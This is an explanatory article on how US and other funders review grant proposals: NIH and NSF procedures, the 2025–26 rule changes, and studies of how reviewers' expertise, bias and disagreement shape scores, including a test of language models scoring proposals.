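# How funders review contested and high-risk research: reviewer expertise, political pressure, and AI safety grants

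## How a research proposal is reviewed and funded

A research grant pays scientists in advance for work whose result nobody can specify. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, use this feature to distinguish grants from other ways of paying for research. A prize goes only to someone who has already succeeded. A lender can ask for the money back, but a funder that makes a grant has no claim on it if the project fails.

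A funder has to decide before there are results, so it judges a plan. United States agencies mostly do this through peer review, in which researchers in the same or related fields assess the proposal. Two of the largest agencies are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a group of institutes and centers that fund medical and biological research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other basic science and engineering. At both, reviewers give advice and an agency employee makes the decision. The outcome depends a good deal on who that employee is and how closely he or she has to follow the advice.

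Suppose an engineer wants to build a medical scanner on a physical principle that nobody has tried. She begins with a call, the funder's published notice of what it will pay for and who may apply. The NSF had more than 200 calls in February 2026 and planned to cut the number to 100 or fewer, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). Fewer, broader calls make it easier for applicants to work out where they fit, but agency staff then spend more time choosing reviewers for each proposal.

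### Two rounds of review at the NIH

If the engineer applies to the NIH, her application normally goes to its Center for Scientific Review, whose staff assign it to a panel of reviewers called a study section. The University of Arizona advises its researchers to look for a suitable study section before applying, since applicants can name their preferred study section and institute on a form. Most members are scientists from outside the federal government who work in the relevant fields, and the NIH appoints them for up to six years.

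Only a few panel members read any one application closely. Seiken's *A Tale Of Two Systems* describes how an administrator names a primary and a secondary reviewer, who present their reports when the panel meets. Open discussion follows, and then the members score the application. The NIH averages the scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of three becomes 30. Lower scores are better. Many applications also receive a percentile, which ranks them against others that the same study section has scored. Albert Einstein College of Medicine tells its researchers that applicants can read a summary statement about three weeks after the meeting. The statement contains the critiques and an account of the discussion.

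The study section judges only scientific and technical merit, and its members may not discuss whether the NIH should fund the application. In the second round, the advisory council of the institute that would pay for the work considers how well the application fits the institute's mission and the needs of public health. The council includes scientists from outside the agency and some members of the public. Program officers, who manage the institute's grants, bring the council a plan of what they would like to fund. An application needs a favorable recommendation from both rounds, but councils do not make the funding decision (NIH Center for Scientific Review, 2022), which is left to the institute's director.

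Until recently, about half of the institutes partly limited the director's discretion with a payline, the score or percentile beyond which they did not normally award grants. An institute set its payline based on its budget, its existing commitments to multi-year grants, and the number of applications it expected. NIH acknowledged in *Implementing a Unified NIH Funding Strategy* (2025) that institutes turned down some applications inside the payline and funded some outside it. In the same notice, it told them to stop relying on paylines, starting with the January 2026 council round. Directors now weigh the scores and written critiques together with the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread of grants, and the available funds.

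Several officials explained the new practice in August 2026 at the webinar *Understanding NIH's Unified Funding Strategy* (NIH, 2026). Nora Volkow directs the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which had funded applications out of rank order for years. Her staff read the full reviews, write to applicants about weaknesses in their methods, and must justify any plan to fund an application that scored poorly. Even an application in the first percentile, the best rank, can still go unfunded.

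Jon Lorsch, the NIH's deputy director for extramural research (research outside the agency's own laboratories), argued at the same event that the change makes peer review more important, because an average score leaves out most of what the reviewers wrote. He has a point about the critiques, but the reviewers' ranking now counts for less, because an applicant inside a payline no longer has a strong, if not certain, claim to the money. NIH (2026) conceded in a blog post that applicants may now find it harder to gauge their chances from their scores.

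### One program officer at the NSF

Fewer people would handle the same proposal at the NSF. A program officer first checks that it is complete and meets the rules of the call. The NSF can return a proposal without review if, for instance, it arrived late, lacks a required section, or repeats a declined proposal without substantial revision.

The program officer then chooses the reviewers. The applicant may suggest reviewers and name people she would prefer not to review her proposal. Some reviewers submit written reviews individually (the NSF calls them ad hoc reviewers), others meet as a panel, and many proposals get both kinds of review. All reviewers apply two criteria, which NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists as intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). After receiving the reviews, the program officer recommends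 an award or a refusal to the division director, who generally makes the final decision. *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025) describes this as the long-standing arrangement.

At the NSF, the same program officer picks the reviewers and decides how to weigh their advice. The NIH deliberately separates these jobs, so the staff who run a study section do not write the funding plan. The NSF's program officers also have wide latitude. *Merit Review Facts*, an older NSF guide for applicants, notes that most funded proposals do not get "Excellent" from every reviewer, and that a proposal that does can still be turned down. A program officer puts together a portfolio, and may favor a proposal because it opens a new area or because it could transform a field despite a high risk of failure.

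In December 2025, a staff memo, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), cut the minimum number of reviews for a full proposal from three to two. In the rare case where the search for outside reviewers fails, an NSF employee with the right expertise may write one of the two. The NSF had just lost 43 days to a government shutdown, and its workforce had shrunk by 18.3% between September 2024 and October 2025. An earlier edition of the agency's rules, NSF's *Chapter III*, referred to three to ten outside reviewers for most proposals.

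Program officers could already decline a proposal with poor written reviews before any panel discussed it, and under the memo the NSF strongly encourages them to do so. They may also recommend an award without discussion when the written reviews are good enough. Panelists can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the program officer has set aside. This may matter more than the number of reviews for a proposal that one reviewer admires and the others dislike, because the admirer has lost a chance to argue for it. However, the NSF's biology directorate told scientific societies that it uses panel discussion for proposals whose scores vary, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

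A larger revision stalled in 2026. The NSF had drafted new grant rules to match a White House Office of Management and Budget proposal that would give political appointees more power over awards across the government. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported in November that the NSF had removed those provisions after commenters objected and would return to them once the White House rule is final. The cuts of December 2025 do not depend on that rule.

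### Award, renewal and termination

After a favorable decision at the NSF, a grants office examines the budget before the agency releases any money. It may also check whether the applicant's institution has sound finances and an accounting system that can handle federal funds. The grant then goes to the institution, usually a university, rather than to the scientist. Some awards now also need the approval of the NSF's Chief Science Officer after the division director signs off. The December 2025 memo sets this requirement in its paragraph on conference grants, to comply with the August 2025 executive order that brought political appointees into grant approval.

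Applicants rejected by the NSF receive the reviews and an explanation, and may resubmit after substantial revision. Under NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process*, renewals go through the same two rounds of review as new applications, so scientists must compete again to extend a grant past its term. Early terminations were a minor part of the system until 2025, when the NIH and the NSF ended thousands of grants, saying they no longer fit the agencies' priorities.

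### What people mean by a risky proposal

The engineer's scanner proposal is high-risk, which here means that it has a substantial chance of not achieving its aims. If the principle turns out to be wrong, the funder will have lost some money and the engineer some years. The NSF has a special type of grant, called EAGER, for exploratory work of this kind. In December 2025 the NSF raised the maximum grant from $300,000 to $400,000, according to a summary by the University of California, San Francisco.

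People also call a proposal risky when the research is hazardous, meaning that its conduct or results could cause serious harm. The usual example is an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, which is a type of gain-of-function research. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it* reported that the NSF stated in draft rules in 2026 that it would not fund work leading to dangerous gain of function. People often fear that such an experiment will succeed. A virologist may be almost certain of producing the more transmissible virus, so the proposal can be hazardous without being high-risk.

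Other proposals are risky to be seen funding because they are contested, meaning that experts or politicians dispute their premise, subject or value. Jesus Soriano, an NSF program officer and the president of its staff union, said in 2025 that employees had to screen proposals for words such as "climate" and "woman", Zhang reported. On Soriano's account, a proposal to extend a fifty-year series of rainfall measurements by five years would be flagged if it mentioned climate, even though the method is reliable and the rain gauges endanger nobody.

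A funder that confuses these three properties will choose the wrong remedy. Tolerating failure makes sense for the scanner but not for the virus, and a biosafety committee will not settle whether climate research deserves public money. A single proposal can have two or all three of the properties, and then it needs more than one kind of scrutiny.

Novelty is the distance between a proposal and existing work, and it does not determine the odds of success. A biologist who proposes to sequence the genome of an obscure deep-sea worm with a standard machine may be the first person to study the animal, but is still very likely to get the genome. A company's proposal to test a fifth drug of a type that has already failed four times is familiar, but the drug will probably fail.

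Novelty and the chance of failure are easy to confuse because reviewers have less to go on when a proposal is new. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, said in the August webinar that an interesting idea may get a weaker score for its methods simply because the approach is very new. Such a score may reflect the reviewers' lack of evidence more than any flaw in the project. Studies of whether reviewers penalize risk therefore have to measure novelty and the chance of failure separately to determine which one reviewers disliked. Stone (2026) announced in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that the NSF would develop new ways to identify novel research.

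### The two errors a funder can make

A funder can err by funding weak work or by rejecting strong work. A project that fails was not necessarily weak. If the scanner had a one-in-ten chance of success and would have been worth a hundred times its cost, funding it was a good decision even if it never produces an image. Azoulay and Li point out that the public agencies that funded research behind the leukemia drug Gleevec and RSA encryption also funded many projects that failed or brought only small gains. The agencies could not have known in advance which projects would succeed.

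With a fixed budget, funding weak projects and rejecting strong ones go together, because each grant to a weak project uses money that could have gone to another. The NSF has many chances to make both errors. It receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, according to R&D World, so it rejects more than four in five.

Funding a weak project leaves much more evidence than rejecting a good one. A funded project has a public title, a public cost and eventually results or a lack of them, all of which a critic can look up. Even good work can look bad for a long time. Azoulay and Li give the example of an NSF-supported study that found a heat-tolerant bacterium in Yellowstone National Park. Anyone looking for waste could have ridiculed the study, but in the 1980s the bacterium became the basis of the polymerase chain reaction, the method of copying DNA that forensic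 laboratories and paternity tests now rely on.

If the NSF had rejected the Yellowstone study, nobody would have blamed the reviewers, because nobody would have known that a technique had been lost. The same is true of most rejections. The proposal stays confidential and the researcher often cannot do the work without the money, so there is no result to check the reviewers' judgment against. Some rejected projects succeed with other funding, and scientists like to tell these stories, but projects that found a second backer are a poor sample of everything the first funder turned down. An official who fears criticism therefore has a standing reason to avoid visible mistakes in what gets funded, even if that means rejecting projects that would have succeeded.

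When a funder receives extra money, it can learn whether it has been wrongly rejecting some applications. According to Volkow, the National Institute on Drug Abuse used stimulus money to fund applications that had just missed its cutoff, and staff later found no differences between these grants and those funded in the usual way. Volkow concluded that scores do not predict success. Her comparison, which she gave without figures, supports only the narrower conclusion that the institute had been rejecting applications near the cutoff that were about as good as some it accepted. It does not show how applications far below the cutoff would have done, since the institute did not fund those even with the extra money. Azoulay and Li recommend that agencies make such comparisons deliberately, by tracking both funded and unfunded scientists and by running randomized trials of their selection methods.

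## What reviewers' expertise does to their scores

Whether a funder rejects strong work depends partly on who reviews it. Reviewers close to a subject usually know more about it and have more reasons to want a particular answer. People who build scanners can tell whether the engineer's detector would pick up a usable signal, while a heart surgeon on the same panel probably cannot. But a scanner builder may also have a rival machine in development, an old friendship with the applicant, or a career built on the established principle.

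### Bias and noise

A simple formula separates the two effects. It treats a reviewer's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is the score that a fully informed and disinterested reviewer would give. Bias is a reviewer's tendency to score certain kinds of proposals too high or too low on average. Noise is the part of the error that varies unpredictably from one review to the next and averages to zero.

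The error in a score is therefore bias plus noise. Squaring it makes errors in both directions count, and gives (bias + noise)² = bias² + 2 × bias × noise + noise². The middle term disappears on average because the noise averages zero, which leaves:

expected squared error = bias² + variance of the noise

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the noise spreads. An outsider with no bias and noise with a standard deviation of 2 points has an expected squared error of 4. An expert who knows the subject better might have noise with a standard deviation of only 1 point. If the expert's bias is half a point, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, far lower than the outsider's. If the bias is 2 points, the error is 4 + 1 = 5, and the funder would do better to ask the outsider. With these noise levels, the expert is the better choice as long as the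 bias stays below about 1.7 points.

Agencies typically base their decisions on a simple average of the reviews (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, *Choose Your Moments*, 2023). Averaging reduces noise but not any bias the reviewers share. The last column below shows the error when four reviewers of the same type score independently.

| Reviewer | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Error of one review | Error of an average of four |
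|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert with a small bias | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Expert with a large bias | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.25 |

Four unbiased outsiders score proposals more accurately than one expert with a small bias, but less accurately than four such experts. The outsiders' advantage over the single expert depends on their having no bias, which a funder cannot assume.

A funder mostly cares about how proposals rank, and a bias that affects them all equally doesn't change the ranking. If one expert reads every proposal and takes two points off each, the best one still comes first. The ranking can change when the bias differs between proposals, either because a reviewer favors some applicants or topics, or because a harsh expert reads one proposal and a lenient outsider reads its competitor.

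### An experiment with random assignment

Agencies choose reviewers for their expertise, so a simple comparison of experts' and outsiders' scores would also reflect differences between the proposals each group receives. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) by working with the administrators of a real grant competition to assign reviewers to proposals at random.

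A United States medical school offered seed grants, which pay for first results, for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The university's president emailed an open call, and 150 people each submitted a proposal, with an average length of about six pages. The top 12 won $2,500 each, and their ideas formed the basis of a later round worth $1 million. The researchers invited 180 members of the school's faculty to review, and 142 accepted. Roughly a third had published on endocrine disease, another third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the field. All were accomplished, with an average of 101 publications.

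Each reviewer received one of ten random batches of 15 proposals. This produced 2,130 reviews, or about 14 for each proposal. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's names, and the reviewers worked alone without knowing who the other reviewers were. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its impact on disease care, patients or research.

To measure intellectual distance, the team used Medical Subject Headings, a list of some 26,600 standard terms for indexing biomedical papers. A trained librarian assigned terms to each proposal, about 12 on average, and the team profiled each reviewer's expertise using the terms on their papers. They represented each proposal and each reviewer as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per term. They measured distance by the angle between the two vectors, which is small when the proposal and the reviewer's papers share many terms. They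 then ranked all the pairs from the closest, at the 1st percentile, to the most distant, at the 100th.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Scores were 1.1 points higher when the reviewer's work was most distant from the proposal than when it was closest, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was overall. When closeness was measured by field alone, reviewers who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, or 1.7 after the team removed the average differences between proposals and between reviewers. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, differences in proposal quality cannot explain the pattern.

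The one-point figure compares extremes, so a funder choosing between realistic reviewers would see a smaller gap. On average, a proposal's closest reviewer was at the 13th percentile of distance, and the whole group was at the 50th. Replacing a typical reviewer with the closest one would lower the expected score by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which could still decide whether a proposal near a cutoff is funded.

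Boudreau and colleagues think that reviewers whose expertise is close to a proposal's topic score it lower because they see more than outsiders do, mostly faults. Anyone can appreciate the value of a diabetes treatment from the summary, but it may take someone who has used the proposed lab test to know that it gives false readings. Close reviewers could also be marking down rivals. In that case, one might expect a sharp drop in scores for the very closest proposals, or for those both close and novel. But scores rose steadily with distance, and the effect of distance did not differ detectably with a proposal's novelty or a reviewer's seniority. The estimates for novelty and seniority have wide margins of error, however, so they weaken the case for rivalry but don't rule it out.

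The experiment also can't show whose scores were more accurate, because nobody knows the true quality of the 150 ideas. A one-point gap could mean the experts scored one point too low, the outsiders scored one point too high, or something in between.

Boudreau and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by ranking the proposals on the closest reviewer's score alone. Proposals moved an average of 32 places out of 150 from their position in the whole group's ranking. Much of that movement would occur with any single reviewer, since one score is noisier than an average of 14. Stronger evidence came from adjusting the experts' scores for each reviewer's general harshness and distance. If noise were the only reason the rankings differed, this adjustment should have brought them closer together. Among the high-quality proposals it moved them further apart, which suggests that experts notice differences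 between good proposals that others miss.

Distant reviewers' scores were no more spread out than those of close reviewers. This seems to contradict the worked example, where the outsider is noisier, but spread is a poor guide to error. A reviewer who cannot tell proposals apart may give them all a cautious 6, and many of those scores will be wrong even though they have no spread.

### The penalty for novelty

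The team also used this competition to study novelty. They listed every pair of subject terms on a proposal and calculated what share had never appeared together in PubMed, a database that then held about 21 million biomedical articles. A proposal that linked a familiar hormone to a technique from another field could therefore score higher on novelty than one that linked the hormone to a familiar disease.

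The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with other measured features held equal. A little more novelty raised the scores of conventional proposals, and the penalty came largely from the most novel fifth.

The evidence for this novelty penalty is weaker than the evidence on distance. Researchers can randomly assign reviewers but not a proposal's novelty, so the team had to adjust statistically for the proposal's topic, the applicant's publication record, and details such as the number of references. They had the necessary data for only 689 reviewer-proposal pairs, or about 50 proposals with 14 reviews each. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrank to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues reply that adding controls generally made the penalty larger, which is the opposite of what one would expect if novel proposals scored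 badly because of some other flaw. The argument is reasonable, but the size of the penalty still depends heavily on the adjustments. An earlier version of the work, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues' *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), reported a milder-sounding drop of 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places among the 150 proposals, for an increase of one standard deviation in novelty.

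According to that earlier version, doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty on novel proposals. The team favors the explanation that experts judge a new idea by extending what they know about old ones, which works badly far from existing research. They concede that very novel proposals may be worth less on average. They also found that reviewers' scores were no more spread out for novel proposals than for others, and wondered whether reviewers can recognize a proposal that is unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did.

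### When reviewers know the applicant

Unlike the reviewers at the medical school, NIH reviewers know whose idea they are reading, and many have followed the applicant's work for years. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied how this familiarity affects the NIH's decisions. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had previously cited the applicant's research.

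Scientists whom reviewers cite tend to be stronger, so simply comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would be misleading. On Li's measure of quality, applications with no related reviewer averaged about 6 citations, and those with one averaged 10 or 11. She therefore compared applicants whom the same number of panel members had cited, and looked at how many of those members were permanent rather than temporary. These applicants had broadly similar records. If permanent members have more influence over a panel, an applicant cited by a permanent member has a stronger advocate than an equally good applicant cited by a temporary one.

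She also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. For each application, she searched for papers that the applicant published within a year of the review meeting and whose titles or abstracts shared at least four meaningful words with the application's title. She then counted the citations to those papers. Work published that soon was usually under way before the panel met, so the grant should have little effect on it. Li checked this by comparing applications on either side of the payline, the cutoff for funding, and found no jump in measured quality there.

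Li found that related reviewers were both more biased and better informed. When they were present, an applicant's chances rose whether the application was good or bad, as expected if reviewers favor people they know. Funding decisions also followed quality more closely, as expected if related reviewers know more.

The favoritism was modest. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, drawing on a 2012 draft of the study, reported that each related permanent member made an applicant about 3% more likely to win funding. The information that related reviewers added affected decisions slightly more than their favoritism did. A summary by the American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, estimated that barring related reviewers would reduce the quality of the research that the NIH funds by around 3%. Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The advantage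 of keeping related reviewers is small enough that a somewhat different measure of quality might reverse it. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because the reviewers who admire an applicant's work may also later cite it.

The 3% leaves out some harms of favoritism, because it is based on the applications that the NIH received and can't count people who never applied. Li told Love that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. In the association's summary, she also worried that students from minorities or rural institutions might see a field as clubby and decide not to enter it.

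### Comparing scores with results

Li could see which panel judged an application, but not each reviewer's score. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) examined individual scores from 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals that the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, received between 2012 and 2018. They used language models to measure how similar each proposal's title and summary were to the reviewer's earlier publications. They also followed the funded projects for at least five years, counting publications, citations, and attention outside academia.

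Across all reviewers, scores were at best weak predictors of how a funded project would do. Only scores from reviewers with close knowledge of the subject predicted the results well, and they did so on all the measures. These reviewers also had more influence on the foundation's decisions, as they should have. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* were more influential too, but their scores were no better at predicting results, so a famous scientist from another field may sway a committee without improving its choices.

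Franzoni and colleagues also found that the experts made larger errors on average than other reviewers, even though the experts' scores were better predictors. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose four projects end up at the 60th, 55th, 40th and 20th percentiles of success. An expert who predicted 95, 90, 40 and 20 would have ranked them correctly but been wrong by 17.5 points on average. An outsider who predicted 50 for all four would have been wrong by only about 14 points, but those predictions wouldn't have helped the funder choose between the projects.

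The foundation's experts were generally accurate when they scored projects poorly, but the projects they scored best often did much less well than the scores implied. Franzoni and colleagues found no sign that a preference for novel research explained the overrating. They suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own area, look for evidence that confirms their views, or deliberately promote weak proposals, but the study did not test these explanations.

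The data have two limitations. Only funded projects have results, and those funded even though an expert disliked them may have had unusual strengths. The paper uses a statistical correction for this, which assumes that reviewers' workloads affect the funding decision but not the later success of the research. The foundation also did not assign reviewers at random. Mainstream topics may be both easier to judge and more likely to get an expert reviewer, which would make experts look like better predictors than they are.

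A registered trial, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, addresses the second problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. Its intervention ran from mid-December 2025 to the end of January 2026. The trial is designed to compare reviewers' predictions with what the projects produced, including publications, media and policy mentions, and clinical collaborations.

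Expertise also affects what reviewers look at. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research asks its reviewers to stress strategic relevance, yet in 2,105 reports they gave research quality about twice as much weight as relevance and four times as much as the applicant's qualifications. Reviewers with more expertise relied less on the applicant's reputation, while those with less seem to have fallen back on it. For example, a reviewer who cannot judge a detector design can still consider where the applicant works. An unknown scientist with a good idea therefore has particular reason to want a reviewer who understands it.

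### Why closeness can hurt or help an applicant

Close reviewers were harsher at the medical school and kinder at the NIH, but the two studies measured different kinds of closeness. Boudreau and colleagues measured distance from a topic, with the names hidden. Li measured a favorable tie to a person, since scientists mostly cite work they find useful. One physicist may know everything about the engineer's type of detector and never have heard of her. Another may have cited her papers for years but have only a general idea of how the new scanner would work. The first is trained to spot faults and the second has a reason to trust her, so their scores can err in opposite directions.

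The settings also differed. The medical school's reviewers scored alone, whereas NIH panels discuss applications before scoring them, so a reviewer who admires an application can persuade others. According to NIH's *Cheat Sheet Reviewer Guide* (2026), the few members who have read an application closely state their final scores after the discussion, which sets a range. Other members may score outside the range, but must give a reason if they have not already spoken. One enthusiast among the close readers can therefore raise many other members' scores. In terms of the formula, the panel members' errors are no longer independent, so averaging removes less of them.

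The Danish results fit less well, since Franzoni and colleagues measured closeness to the topic and still found that reviewers overrated their favorites. But they examined the size of the errors behind high and low scores, while Boudreau and colleagues compared average scores. An expert can score most proposals in a field harshly and still be much too generous to the two or three they like best. This would fit both studies, though neither tested it directly.

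### Choosing reviewers and handling conflicts

The evidence gives funders little reason to replace experts with neutral outsiders, but it suggests taking some care over who counts as an expert. Many funders leave this partly to the reviewers themselves. The European Science Foundation's *Reviewer Full Guidelines* (2025) tell reviewers to check that a proposal lies within their area before accepting it. At the Swedish research council Formas, panel members assess their own competence for every application and report any conflict of interest, and four of them then review it, according to Formas' *The application assessment process*. Self-assessment takes little effort and draws on knowledge that reviewers never published, but people who know little about a subject may not realize what they are missing. Program officers could check these self-assessments by comparing a proposal with a reviewer's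 publications, as the researchers did with subject terms or language models.

The methods based on Medical Subject Headings and language models both use only published text, so they would miss a reviewer who has just moved into a field. They are most useful for spotting reviewers who claim more expertise than their papers support.

Funders could also adjust scores before comparing proposals. Boudreau and colleagues propose subtracting each reviewer's usual leniency or severity and correcting for the distance between the reviewer's expertise and the proposal's topic. Each reviewer would have to read several proposals, because a single low score could mean either a severe reviewer or a weak proposal. This would be hard for an NSF proposal with only two written reviews from people who have read nothing else in the competition. Funders would also need to base the distance correction on their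 own data. If the NIH used the medical school's figures and added points whenever a reviewer close to the topic scored an application, it might further help applicants whom the panel already favored.

Program officers who read the critiques can make a rougher adjustment. At the Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation, experts' low scores were more reliable than their high ones. So an expert's specific objection deserves weight even when reviewers from outside the field are enthusiastic, and someone with no stake in the field should double-check an expert's praise.

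Conflict-of-interest rules can remove a reviewer's knowledge along with their bias. At the NIH, reviewers with a conflict leave the room and return only after the others have scored the application. This is probably worthwhile when the reviewer is a close collaborator or direct competitor of the applicant. Li's findings don't weaken the case for excluding those reviewers, because she studied citations, a much weaker tie than a shared laboratory or grant. But her findings are a reason not to exclude everyone who has cited the applicant. In a small field such as AI safety research, a ban that broad could exclude most of the people able to judge the proposal.

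A funder could also let an expert with a conflict of interest answer written technical questions without giving a score. The scanner builder with a rival machine could explain why the detector might fail. Reviewers with nothing to gain could then ask the engineer for her reply before deciding how much the objection matters.

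## Reviewer disagreement and the averaging of scores

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on the NIH's scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Proposal A gets 3, 3 and 3. Proposal B, the engineer's scanner, gets 1, 1 and 8. A averages 3.0 and B averages 3.3, so a funder with a payline of 3.0 would fund only A, even though two of the three reviewers gave B the best possible score. If the funder used the median (the middle score) instead, B would rank first, because its median is 1 and A's is 3. NIH institutes no longer rely on paylines, but they still receive the averages.

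The funder can't tell from an average of 3.3 why B got an 8. The third reviewer may have built a similar detector and found that it doesn't work, in which case B deserves a worse score than 3.3. He may also have misread the proposal, in which case B deserves a much better one. Or all three reviewers may think that the scanner will probably fail but would be very valuable if it worked, and disagree about whether to take that risk. A misreading is noise that more reviewers would dilute, but a known fault or a dispute about risk is information that the funder loses by looking only at the average.

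The 0.3-point gap between A and B means little by itself. If each reviewer's noise has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of n reviews has a standard deviation of √(2/n). With three reviewers per proposal, that is about 0.8 points, more than twice the gap. The funder would need about 89 reviewers per proposal for the gap to be twice the standard deviation. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* concludes that separating applications less than a point apart takes more reviewers than the NIH had been considering.

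However, noise of that size would almost never produce both a 1 and an 8 for the same proposal. Either reviewers' scores are much noisier than this, or B's reviewers have a real disagreement.

### How much reviewers disagree

The NIH does not release individual reviewers' scores, so Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, re-created its review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written critiques. An application's result seemed to depend more on who read it than on what it proposed. Hamilton (2018) reported in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was internally consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. For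 example, two reviewers who found the same four weaknesses might give scores of 3 and 5.

This result applies to good applications, since all 25 came from projects that the NIH eventually funded. UW–Madison, where the team was based, said the reviewers could not distinguish among the proposals left once the weaker ones are gone. Reviewers agree more about weak proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Funders with little money have to choose among the top-scoring applications.

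Graves and colleagues (2011) estimated how this disagreement affects funding decisions in Australia by repeatedly redrawing panel scores to imitate the effect of using different reviewers. Wang (2026) summarizes the results in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (a golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject). Of 620 funded grants, 59% would sometimes have lost with other reviewers, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications won in every draw. The 59% includes grants that lost in only a few draws, so it does not mean that most awards were decided by chance. Wang also cites an earlier study by Mayo and colleagues (2006), in which even the top-ranked proposal in a competition would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it.

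Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and attributed only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers, such as some being harsh about everything. Differences between applications accounted for another 24.1%, and 55.2% was not explained by anything they measured. Correcting for each reviewer's severity, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest, may therefore help less than hoped. But the Norwegian team measured how far each score lay from the application's average in either direction, and mild harshness may not show up well on that measure. The 24.1% suggests that some applications divide reviewers more than others, but some of it would appear by chance, because the reviewers of an application share the average from which their distances are measured.

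Reviewers disagree less at some funders than at others. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for that European Union program, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. But if nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers can agree closely without being able to tell which proposals are better.

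Adding reviewers makes an average more reliable, and a standard formula shows by how much. If one reviewer's scores have reliability r (the share of their variation that comes from real differences between applications), the average of k reviewers has reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several estimates of agreement between reviewers (r) close to 0.2, though also one of 0.80. If r is 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of two, the NSF's new minimum, has a reliability of only 0.33. Reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call good, would take 12 reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that it would take 6 to 15, based on the reliabilities reported at various funders.

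Few funders can find 12 reviewers for every proposal, but language models could supply extra reviews cheaply. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six freely downloadable models score 2,267 proposals to two UK research councils. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with varied instructions. The average of its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with individual members of the final selection panels was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panelists. The models received only parts of each proposal, and the secure computer system limited the team to medium-sized models, so larger ones might do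 better. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one early reviewer or help to pick out the weakest proposals. However, their test measured agreement with people, and a funder can't use a model that tracks the average reviewer to judge whether B's 8 was right.

### What panel discussion changes

Discussion could in principle correct a reviewer's misreading before a proposal loses funding because of it. To test whether discussion makes scores more reliable, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 medical research proposals in Finland. According to Wang, the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

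Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recorded the discussions in four simulated NIH panels. These panels reviewed the same 25 applications as in the 2018 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Discussion brought reviewers' scores closer together within each panel. In two of the panels, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores from an application's assigned reviewers fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. But scores moved further apart across panels, and the average gap between the most and least favorable panels grew from 0.7 points to 1.3. This comparison covers only the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

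Two panels gave the same application a preliminary average of 3.0 but reached different final scores. In one panel, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that a 4 was very favorable given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed their scores to 5. That panel's final score was 50 on the NIH's multiplied scale, while the other panel's was 30. With a payline of 30, the application would have been funded only if the second panel had reviewed it.

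Each panel seems to work out its own idea of what a score means, so close agreement within a panel is poor evidence that its score is accurate.

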